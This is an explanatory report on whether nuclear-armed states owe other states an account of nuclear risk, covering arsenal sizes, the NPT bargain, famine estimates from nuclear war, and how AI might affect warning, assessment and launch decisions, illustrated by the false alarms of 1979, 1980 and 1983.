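# Holding nuclear powers accountable to other states for nuclear risk and AI in launch decisions

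## Who controls nuclear weapons, and what accountability would require

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some other states, such as Germany and Japan, rely on an ally's weapons for protection. A nuclear war would harm non-nuclear states too, even those that took no part in it. Diplomats and scholars have argued for decades about whether the nine nuclear powers owe the rest of the world an account of this danger, and what could oblige them to give one. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces are bringing into the secret systems they use to detect attacks and control their weapons.

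### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. Some 4,012 warheads were on missiles or at air bases, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, ready for launch at short notice. Nearly all the warheads on high alert were Russian or American.

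The breakdown by country comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally that the Federation of American Scientists has since updated to 2026.

| State | Standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Warheads available for use | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | recognised | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | recognised | 3,700 | 5,042 |
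| China | recognised | 620 | 620 |
| France | recognised | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | recognised | 225 | 225 |
| India | never joined | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | never joined | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | never joined | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | announced withdrawal in 2003 | 60 | 60 |

These figures differ a good deal in quality. The American figure builds on numbers the government has released. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. It has probably made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 90, based on the number of aircraft and missiles that could carry them. No international body counts warheads in any of the nine states.

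The total number of nuclear warheads in the world still falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The estimate of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 during 2025, partly because SIPRI revised its assessment of Russia's forces.

### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A cutoff date separates the first five rows of the table from the last four. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) and in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so, and the same five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state, by giving up its weapons. Any of the five can also block changes to the treaty,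 because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including all five.

The non-nuclear parties promised not to make nuclear weapons or receive them from anyone, and they agreed to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. The treaty confirmed their right to nuclear energy. The five's commitments in return are mainly in Article VI, where each party promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective steps to end the nuclear arms race soon and to bring about nuclear disarmament. Each party also undertakes to negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control".

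The wording binds Brazil and Japan as much as the five, although only the five have nuclear arsenals to negotiate away. It sets no date for disarmament, names nobody to judge whether a party has negotiated in good faith, and attaches no penalty. The nearest thing to a judge is the review conference, which the parties hold every five years or so to examine how the treaty is working.

By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the non-nuclear side of the exchange through safeguards, the accounting and inspection it uses to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks on the ground at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. For a non-nuclear party, safeguards cover all nuclear material in the country, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. If the agency finds that a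 state has broken its agreement, its board can report that state to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

The five have no such duty, as IAEA's *Legally bound* notes. They have volunteered some civilian facilities, and the IAEA picks a few of these to inspect, ten across all five countries in 2024, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The offers were meant to calm non-nuclear states' worry that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement* by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. Nobody inspects the weapons. In India, Pakistan and Israel, the IAEA checks only the items listed in particular agreements, and North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

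Many non-nuclear governments think this imbalance means the nuclear powers owe something to other states, and so does the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that at the close of the 2026 review conference she told the five nuclear-weapon states they were wrong to expect others to keep their non-proliferation promises while neglecting their own obligations under Article VI.

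### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and decides on, orders and carries out a launch. The American system is the best documented. Satellites detect the heat of a rising missile, and ground radars later track the object in flight. Officers in warning centres compare the two kinds of signal and judge whether the alarm is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading. If they take the alarm seriously, senior commanders brief the president over a secure line and set out options that planners prepared long before. The president then chooses an option or decides to do nothing.

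A president who orders a strike must next prove their identity by reading out a code from a card. This step, called authentication, does not test whether the order is wise. Headquarters then turns the order into a short coded message and transmits it over several separate channels to submarines, bombers and missile silos. The crews compare the message with codes in their own safes, and at least two people must act together to launch.

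A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast can take much less. The president may therefore have only minutes to decide, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The pressure comes partly from the weapons' design, because a single missile carrying several warheads can destroy missiles in up to ten silos, so a leader who waits may lose much of the land-based force. Kristensen and Korda note that Russia and the United States have for decades cited this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, which adds a slow and visible step before any launch, but it is building an early-warning system and may have begun to deploy a few warheads. A leader can also order a strike without any alarm, in which case the sequence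 starts at the briefing.

States differ on who may order a nuclear launch. In the United States the president alone may do so, and no law requires the consent of Congress or the defence secretary. Officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order, but none can veto a lawful one. In the United Kingdom the prime minister holds this authority and also writes a sealed letter of instructions for the commander of each missile submarine, in case an attack destroys the government. India gives the authority to the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority, a committee that the prime minister chairs.

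Other states have almost no role in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe, and allied pilots would fly some of them to their targets, but only after the American president had released the weapons. All nine nuclear-armed governments keep their command systems highly secret, so outsiders cannot easily see how they work. Kristensen and Korda can report only an assumption that AI mainly does support work in these systems, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and so far has little part in targeting or crisis decisions.

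### What it means to be accountable

Two American political scientists, Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, define accountability in a way that applies between states as well as within them. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) call an actor accountable when others have the right to hold it to a set of standards, judge whether it has met them and impose sanctions if it has not. Both sides must broadly accept the standards, and accept the judges' right to judge. The judges need information, and the actor must answer for what it did or failed to do. The definition therefore has four parts: a standard, information, questioning and a consequence.

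People loosely apply the word "accountability" to many other constraints on power. A state that holds back because its rival could destroy it is constrained, but it is not accountable to that rival. Grant and Keohane make this point about the old European balance of power, and it also applies to nuclear deterrence. They also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. Requiring Congress to approve a launch beforehand would be a check. Accountability works after the act, through exposure, judgement and sanction, and it shapes conduct in advance only because the powerful expect it.

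After a large nuclear exchange, there may be nobody left who can judge it. Accountability for nuclear risk therefore has to cover what governments do in peacetime: how many warheads they keep on alert, how they test their warning systems, what they change after a false alarm, and which tasks they assign to software. These choices create the risk, and others can question them before weapons are used.

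Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who is entitled to demand an account from those in power. On the delegation model, it is the people who granted the power, and on the participation model, it is the people affected by its use. In a democracy these groups largely coincide, since voters choose a government and then live under its laws. With nuclear weapons, the people affected can include many who never granted the power. Americans gave their president authority over a launch through their constitution and their votes, but fallout could also drift over Mexico, whose citizens granted no such authority. The president owes Mexicans an account only on the participation model. More democracy in the United States would not close this gap in accountability because, as Grant and Keohane warn, the devices that make a government responsive to its own citizens can work against everyone else.

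The participation model also has a problem, because if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Grant and Keohane conclude that there is no global public with a settled membership to exercise such a right. The objection seems weaker where the claimants are governments, since there is a list of states and they already meet at the United Nations. That still leaves open whether an affected state may demand a report, a hearing or a say in the decision.

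The NPT fits neither model neatly. Non-nuclear states did not give the five nuclear-weapon states their weapons, but they gave up the option of building their own. In 1995 they also agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, which reduced their leverage. In return they wanted better ways to hold the five to their commitments, an idea known as "permanence with accountability", as Hartwell and Spilman (2026) recount in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. The non-nuclear states' claim is closer to that of a party to a contract that has kept its side of the deal and wants to know whether the other party has.

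A state can have a claim against a nuclear power without being able to enforce it. Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, including courts, supervision and control of budgets. Only two, the judgement of other states and damage to reputation, apply to very powerful states with any consistency. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq, but the United States went ahead and was largely immune from sanctions.

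Some scholars would not call such pressure accountability. Keohane (2006) replied to a colleague who wanted to reserve the word for highly institutionalised arrangements in which the judges have specific entitlements. Keohane sympathised with the wish for precision but had doubts about such a sharp division. Few of the means of pressure available to non-nuclear states would meet the stricter definition. The wider definition includes many of them, but then one has to ask in each case how much a bad reputation actually harms a nuclear power.

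### Why a published number is not enough

In 2024 the United States disclosed that it had 3,748 warheads in its stockpile in September 2023. Kristensen and colleagues call the release "a brief victory for nuclear accountability in a democratic country". By Grant and Keohane's definition, it was transparency, which is one part of accountability. No rule limited the size of the stockpile, so other states had no standard to judge the figure against. They also could not send inspectors to verify it and had no right to an explanation of it.

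The United States also faced no consequences when it withheld its warhead count. It published the figure from 2010 to 2018, stopped in 2019, resumed in 2021, then withheld it again until 2024. Britain stopped publishing its operational figures in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too. Hartwell and Spilman, whose study the British government funded, describe such unilateral disclosures as discretionary, reversible and often impossible to verify.

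New START, signed in 2010, made the United States and Russia accountable to each other for their deployed strategic warheads. Each accepted a ceiling of 1,550, shared data and admitted the other's inspectors. Each could also raise doubts in a joint commission and withdraw if the other cheated. Other states could see only the totals that the two countries chose to publish. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

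Four questions therefore apply to any arrangement that is supposed to make a nuclear power answer to other states, whether it is a leader's promise, a vote or a court case:

1. What standard must the nuclear power meet, and has it accepted that standard?
2. What information must it give, and can anyone check it?
3. Who may question it, and does it have to reply?
4. What happens to it if it falls short?

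## Why states without nuclear weapons say they are owed an account

Non-nuclear governments give four main reasons why the nuclear powers should answer to them. First, a nuclear war would kill people in countries that took no part in it. Second, those countries live with the danger every year, though they never agreed to it. Third, most of them gave up the option of building nuclear weapons in return for promises. Fourth, people whose lives depend on a decision should have some say in it. One can accept some of these reasons and reject others, and not every reason applies to all nine nuclear powers.

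The largest group making the argument is the Non-Aligned Movement, about 120 mostly African, Asian and Latin American states. Its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) says nuclear disarmament remains the movement's "highest priority". The New Agenda Coalition has six members: Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. In a 2024 working paper for the NPT meetings, it complained of a "further decrease in already low levels of transparency and accountability" on disarmament.

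Twelve states make a milder version of this claim in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). At least seven of them, including Japan, Germany and Poland, rely on American nuclear protection. The twelve states point out that the NPT has no "specific accountability mechanism" for disarmament. "To foster accountability", they ask the five nuclear-weapon states to publish their nuclear doctrines, the policies on when they might use the weapons.

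### Harm that crosses borders

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and enough burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere. Rain cannot wash soot out at that height, so it would stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. Harvests could then fail in countries that no bomb had hit.

The main estimates of such a famine date from 2022, when an international team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists estimated how six hypothetical nuclear wars would affect the food supply of individual countries. The team assumed an amount of soot for each war and used a climate model to calculate how it would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They then used crop and fishery models to estimate the resulting harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and catches of sea fish. Finally, they calculated how many calories each country would have after its food stores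 ran out.

The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. The last war in the table includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Force of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
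| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even the smallest simulated war cut the calories in the world's main crops by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since UN food statistics began in 1961. The largest cut them by about 90%. Being far from the fighting gave little protection, because cooling harms farming most at high northern latitudes. When a war between India and Pakistan produced 27 million tonnes of soot, China, Russia, the United States, France, Britain and North Korea lost between 30% and 86% of their calories from crops and fish. India and Pakistan lost less than 10% to the change in climate, though the bombs would have destroyed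 much else there.

Much of the estimated famine death toll depends on a guess about how governments would respond. The last column assumes that all international food trade stops and that each country gives people half the grain it used to feed to animals. If countries instead shared food evenly, wasted none and ate all the crops meant for livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

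Scientists are less sure about the soot itself. The US Congress ordered a review of the whole chain from explosion to famine, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee, which ran no models of its own, found that scientists know little about how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how high the smoke would rise. Uncertainty accumulates with each step, and the National Academies concluded that this prevents precise figures for the outcome of any given war.

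The committee also proposed that future studies model four wars, using 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The 2022 team's largest war used 4,400, more than all nine nuclear powers had on missiles or at air bases at the start of 2026. The figure of 5.3 billion people is therefore at the top of the range. But the committee's instructions left out radioactive fallout, which the wind can carry across borders.

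According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about how severely nuclear war would cool the planet, and the split largely follows who employs them. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. The studies mostly agree that soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they differ on how much soot would get there. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories have a stake in the answer, since a nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. Their criticisms may still be right, and Ross accepts that the uncertainties are real. Ross also reports that the laboratories have far greater resources than the universities but do not work with them on the question, so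 outsiders learn of the laboratories' research from conference talks and publications.

An exact estimate of the harm matters less for the claim that a nuclear war would hurt outsiders than it does for planning food stores. The National Academies' committee warned that supply chains, finance and communications could spread a local shock around the world, even without any change in the climate. The claim is weakest for a single explosion, which might do most of its damage inside one country.

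Some of the harm has already happened, so the case for an account of it does not depend on climate models. Algeria told the 2026 review conference about lasting damage to health and the environment from French nuclear tests on its territory. It said France had refused to provide information or compensation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a bulletin by disarmament campaigners.

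### A study the nuclear powers did not control

In December 2024, non-nuclear states used their majority at the United Nations to commission their own assessment. The General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) set up an independent panel of 21 scientists, appointed by the Secretary-General to serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel is to examine the effects of a nuclear war "on a local, regional and planetary scale" over days, weeks and decades, including the effects of radiation, which the American review omitted.

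The panel first met in September 2025 and divided into three groups, its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee. One group studies blast, fire, radiation and climate, another studies the direct damage to people, farming and ecosystems, and the third studies the knock-on effects on economies and governments (Cetto, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). In April 2026 the panel took comments from governments and campaigners at the NPT review conference (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026). The General Assembly will consider the final report in 2027, almost forty years after the last UN study of the subject.

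In committee, 144 states voted for the panel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024). Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. China voted in favour and the other five nuclear powers abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*.

Britain's disarmament ambassador, Riley, said in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that governments have known since the 1960s that a nuclear war could be devastating, and that a panel could neither produce new evidence nor bring disarmament closer. Riley also called the panel's aims "ill-defined and ambiguous". The claim about new evidence is hard to reconcile with the American review, which appeared the following year and lists many pages of open questions. The UN's disarmament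 chief has since argued, in a speech published by UNODA (2026), that governments must explain why a nuclear war cannot be won, not just repeat that it cannot.

The panel's mandate covers the effects of a war, but not how likely one is or what any nuclear power is doing to prevent it.

### A risk nobody agreed to

A small yearly risk can add up to a large one over a lifetime. If the chance of a nuclear war is p every year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one war in that time is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

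An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to about 5% over 50 years, and an annual risk of 1% adds up to about 39%. Halving the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% would lower the 50-year risk to about 22%, so a safer warning system or a slower launch procedure could matter a great deal to people who never hear of it.

Nobody knows the annual risk of nuclear war. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the record is too short to tell a low risk from a moderate one. At an annual risk of 0.1%, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war is about 92%, and at 1% it is still about 45%. Only much higher risks look implausible, since at 5% the chance would be about 2%. The risk also varies from year to year. It must have been far higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in the calm years after the Cold War.

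Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear politics, argues that past crises ended without a nuclear explosion because of luck as well as good management. If he is right, eighty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence that governments control their weapons well than officials tend to assume. Close calls, such as false alarms and orders that someone nearly gave, would be better evidence, but governments keep much of that information secret.

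Countries often impose risks on each other, such as by burning coal or running airports near a border, and they could not get the consent of more than 180 governments for each one. A lack of consent therefore cannot give every state a veto, but it can more plausibly support a duty to tell other states what the risk is and what is being done to reduce it. Governments have accepted such a duty for civilian reactors. A 1986 convention requires a state to notify others if a reactor accident could spread dangerous radiation to them, but notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

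### What the bargain was

The claim based on the NPT differs from the others because the nuclear-weapon states themselves accepted the standard. Most non-nuclear parties gave up only the option of building nuclear weapons, but South Africa dismantled bombs it had built, and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Both countries pressed for disarmament at the General Assembly in September 2026, according to *At the UN* (2026), published by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. At the treaty's review conference that spring, Costa Rica said the treaty had not made a world free of nuclear weapons but had "created the obligation to build one".

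The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* argues that none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can credibly say it is meeting its disarmament obligation under Article VI. France maintains that it is in full compliance, but it is adding warheads. Other governments hear that the world is too dangerous for disarmament at present. Brazil answered at the conference that political decisions shape the state of the world, and several delegations pointed out that the treaty does not require the world to become safer before disarmament. But the loose wording of Article VI leaves the five room to argue.

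The five did little in 2026 to show that they take the bargain seriously. They forced a call to begin disarmament negotiations out of the draft final document, then removed even the milder requests that they be more transparent and accountable, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The bargain, though, gave non-nuclear states more than a promise of disarmament. They also benefit when their neighbours renounce the bomb, and they have a recognised right to nuclear energy. They can therefore claim only that part of what they were promised is still owed. This claim is also narrower than the claims from harm and risk, because it does not cover the four nuclear powers outside the treaty.

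### A say for those affected

Grant and Keohane's participation model of accountability, applied to states, holds that states affected by a decision should share in making it. Nick Ritchie, a British scholar of nuclear politics, describes the nuclear order as hegemonic, meaning that a few powerful states settled which arsenals count as legitimate and built institutions that lead other states to treat the result as normal. Fuller reports from the nuclear powers will not satisfy those who accept this view, because they object to those powers deciding the terms alone.

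The twelve states of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative want published nuclear doctrines, comparable figures on warheads, and meetings where other states can ask questions. These requests concern peacetime policy, when there is time to ask and answer. They are for far less than a say in launch decisions. A president with minutes to decide could not consult 180 governments, and a nuclear threat that needed their approval would deter nobody.

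### Deterrence, allies and democracies

Nuclear deterrence may protect non-nuclear states too. If fear of retaliation has prevented a third world war, then Brazil and Kenya have benefited from arsenals that other countries paid for. At the 2026 conference, members of NATO, the American-led alliance, made the related argument that sharing American weapons with allies keeps other European states from seeking their own. Reaching Critical Will rejects this argument and notes that the same governments condemn Russia for sharing weapons with Belarus. Indonesia replied that deterrence may be said to prevent war but "also sustains the conditions for its escalation".

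Nobody can count the wars that deterrence has prevented or measure the probability of nuclear war. If deterrence does work, that would be a reason to keep the weapons, but it would not excuse their owners from accounting to other states for how they handle them. Investigators look into airliner near misses even though passengers benefit from flying.

Allies under a nuclear umbrella are owed an account, but they also owe one, because they accepted the risk in exchange for protection and some of them host American nuclear bombs. The New Agenda Coalition lists such arrangements among its complaints. Germany can reasonably demand that the United States explain its doctrine, but Mexico, which sits with Germany in the twelve-state initiative, could fairly ask Germany to explain its own part. Allies have less to account for than the nuclear powers do, since they cannot order a launch.

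States protected by nuclear-armed allies do not always side with them. According to Reaching Critical Will, France and Britain reportedly pressed NATO members to vote against the scientific panel, but none did. Some voted for it and others abstained.

A government answers first to its own citizens. An American president swears an oath to the American constitution, and has good reason to withhold details of the warning system if publishing them would expose Americans to attack. But much of what other states ask for, such as a total number of warheads, is less sensitive. An account given to a country's own citizens can also inform people abroad. Congress ordered the National Academies' review for American purposes, but people in Kenya can read it too. This works only where a legislature wants the information, so other states cannot rely on it in the case of North Korea.

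A more practical worry is that demands for openness will fall mainly on democracies. Pressure works best on governments that face a free press and elections, and campaigners have more to quote from states that publish more. The opening editorial of Reaching Critical Will's bulletin has several paragraphs on American conduct and one on China and Russia together, though the United States was then at war with Iran. If Britain reports in full and Russia does not, Britain may get only criticism in return.

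The twelve states proposed that all five report the same kinds of figures on a standard form. This partly addresses this worry, because other states could see if one of the five refused, but the proposal sets no penalty for refusing. It also leaves out the four nuclear powers outside the treaty, only some of which are democracies.

### What artificial intelligence adds

AI gives non-nuclear states a new reason to ask for an account, because it could change the risk of war even if the number of warheads stays the same. Speakers at a forum before the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Former presidents of the UN General Assembly also named AI among the causes of a dangerous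 nuclear escalation (Diário de Notícias, *Ex-presidentes da Assembleia Geral da ONU alertam para escalada nuclear*).

AI may also lower the risk, for instance by helping officers recognise a false alarm. People outside the nuclear powers cannot tell which effect is larger. Researchers can estimate even a secret arsenal from outside, but satellite images cannot show them a program that ranks warnings or drafts options.

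The claims based on harm and lack of consent extend easily to AI, since a few governments choose the software and everyone would bear the consequences of a mistake. The claim based on the NPT bargain is harder to extend, because the treaty dates from the 1960s, deals with weapons, tests and nuclear material, and sets no standard for warning systems. A non-nuclear state can ask the five nuclear-weapon states to explain their use of AI, but no article of the treaty obliges them to keep a person in charge.

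Campaigners are trying to fill that gap. At the ban treaty's review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, urged governments to demand that the five begin technical talks on the risks of AI in nuclear systems and "regularly report on their progress". Its paper, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), also calls for a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. None of its requests on AI apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

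## What AI changes in a launch decision

AI could be used at every step of a launch decision, from the first satellite reading to the coded message that reaches a submarine. Governments have disclosed little about where they already use it. Most of what outsiders write about it is inferred from how similar software behaves in medicine, aviation and conventional war.

### What governments have disclosed

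The plainest statements come from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help staff interpret huge amounts of data. In October 2024, the commander at the time said that AI gives a "decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes both. Neither statement specifies a task, so either could refer to software that predicts when a bomber needs a new part or software that rates a missile warning.

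The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control aims to link sensors and forces across the armed services in one network, with AI sorting and analysing the data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into this network. The network is far from finished, and in 2025 Congress's auditors were still asking the Pentagon for a framework to guide its spending and measure progress.

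Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether the link to the leadership still worked and, if not, passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer still had to take the last step, but had little to go on except the system's indication that the government was gone.

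Some American scholars have argued that the United States should build its own Dead Hand. Besides being fast, such a system might make nuclear threats more believable, because a leader may be bluffing, while a computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless programmed otherwise. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea by asking British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. In all three groups they found at least some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective when a machine would carry it out, though the results were uneven. They do not recommend such systems, but their finding suggests that a government could have a reason to give up human control deliberately and let its enemies know. Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that humans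 will stay in control.

### From the sensor to the submarine

The American statements do not tie AI to any one step in the launch sequence, so its effect at each step has to be inferred.

AI could most plainly help with detection. Software trained on many recordings might distinguish a rocket's heat from a forest fire more reliably than fixed rules do, and it would not get tired. Schwartz and Horowitz report the hope that earlier and more accurate warning would give leaders more time to think. But nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely on test launches and simulations, and the software might confidently misclassify anything unlike them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also warns of drift, when conditions no longer match a model's training data, and of enemies who craft signals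 to cause errors.

Software could combine satellite and radar signals faster than warning officers do and point out contradictions they had missed. It could also hide a contradiction if it showed an officer only a single score for the likelihood of attack, because the officer could not tell whether two sensors agreed or one faulty feed had dominated the result.

Someone must then judge what the other side intends. AI could search intelligence reports for signs that a suspicious launch is a test or an exercise, which might calm a crisis. It could also find a pattern of preparations for an attack where there is none. Developers can test a program that recognises rockets on thousands of rockets, but they have only a handful of past nuclear crises on which to test one that estimates a leader's intentions.

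AI could adapt the president's prepared options to the situation and estimate the consequences of each, including fallout over neighbouring countries. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may get machine-made menus that leave out more creative solutions. A president who picks from such a menu formally keeps control, but the software has determined many of the options.

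AI could prevent some mistakes in strike planning by checking target lists for outdated entries. It could also help find an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this would make a disarming first strike more feasible, and that every nuclear power would then have to assume its own weapons were less safe. A state that believed its rival could track its weapons would face even more pressure to launch early, whether or not the tracking worked.

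Finally, the order has to reach the crews. Software could find a working channel if an attack destroyed the others, and a leader who trusts that an order will get through later has less reason to give it now. Intrusion is the main worry at this step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI can strengthen computer defences but is also a powerful tool for breaking them, which could expose command and control to new threats. Because crews authenticate every order, an intruder would probably find it easier to block a message or corrupt warning data than to forge a launch order.

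Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide depends on how governments use the minutes it saves. If software confirms a warning two minutes sooner, the president could have two more minutes to decide. But a military could instead use those minutes to shorten its procedures, and its rival might feel obliged to do the same.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training scenario that had entered the live warning system by mistake. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which were detecting nothing, and within about six minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not on board.

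On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Other command posts saw different numbers, which made officers suspicious, and NORAD's sensors showed no attack. The false warnings returned three days later. Engineers traced them to a failing computer chip in a communications device that constantly sent test messages. The messages were meant to have zeros where the number of missiles would go, but the chip had put in twos.

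In the third alarm, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed any launch. Sunlight on high clouds had registered as the heat of rockets. Petrov later admitted that he had been unsure.

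AI would probably have helped most in 1983, when the error came from the sensor. In the two American cases, the sensors worked but the computers failed, and officers caught the errors by checking the sensors directly. The 1979 scenario was designed to look like a real attack, so a program trained to recognise attacks might well have classified it as one. A system that replaced the separate sensor readings with a single score would have made the officers' check harder.

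### How much an alarm proves

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that on any given day the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without one it raises a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, or about once every three years. The probability that an alarm is right is then:

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

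Over ten million days, the same assumptions give 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. On the other 9,999,000 days it would raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about 9% of the alarms (990 of 10,989) would be real. A 1 in 10,000 daily chance of attack adds up to about 3.6% a year, which is a high estimate for ordinary times. If the annual risk were 1%, fewer than 3% of alarms would be real.

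The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm, as above | 9% |
| The system detects 99.9% of attacks | 9% |
| False alarms are ten times rarer | 50% |
| The prior chance is 1 in 100, as in a severe crisis | 91% |
| A second, independent sensor of the same quality agrees | 99% |
| A second sensor agrees, but shares half of the first one's false alarms | 16% |
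| A second, independent sensor that should see the attack sees nothing | 0.1% |

Reducing false alarms matters far more here than improving detection, which makes little difference. AI that cut false alarms tenfold would be a real improvement, but an alarm would still have no more than an even chance of being correct. The value of a second sensor depends almost entirely on its independence from the first. If the same software processes both signals, a single flaw can make both wrongly indicate an attack, and the probability of an attack could be 16% when an officer believes it is 99%.

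The chance of an attack before the alarm sounds matters just as much, and missile sensors can't measure it. The same alarm is much more likely to be real in a severe crisis than on a quiet day. Software that assesses an adversary's intent could therefore be dangerous even if it were not connected to the warning system. If its assessments led leaders to think an attack was likely, they would be far more willing to believe the next false alarm.

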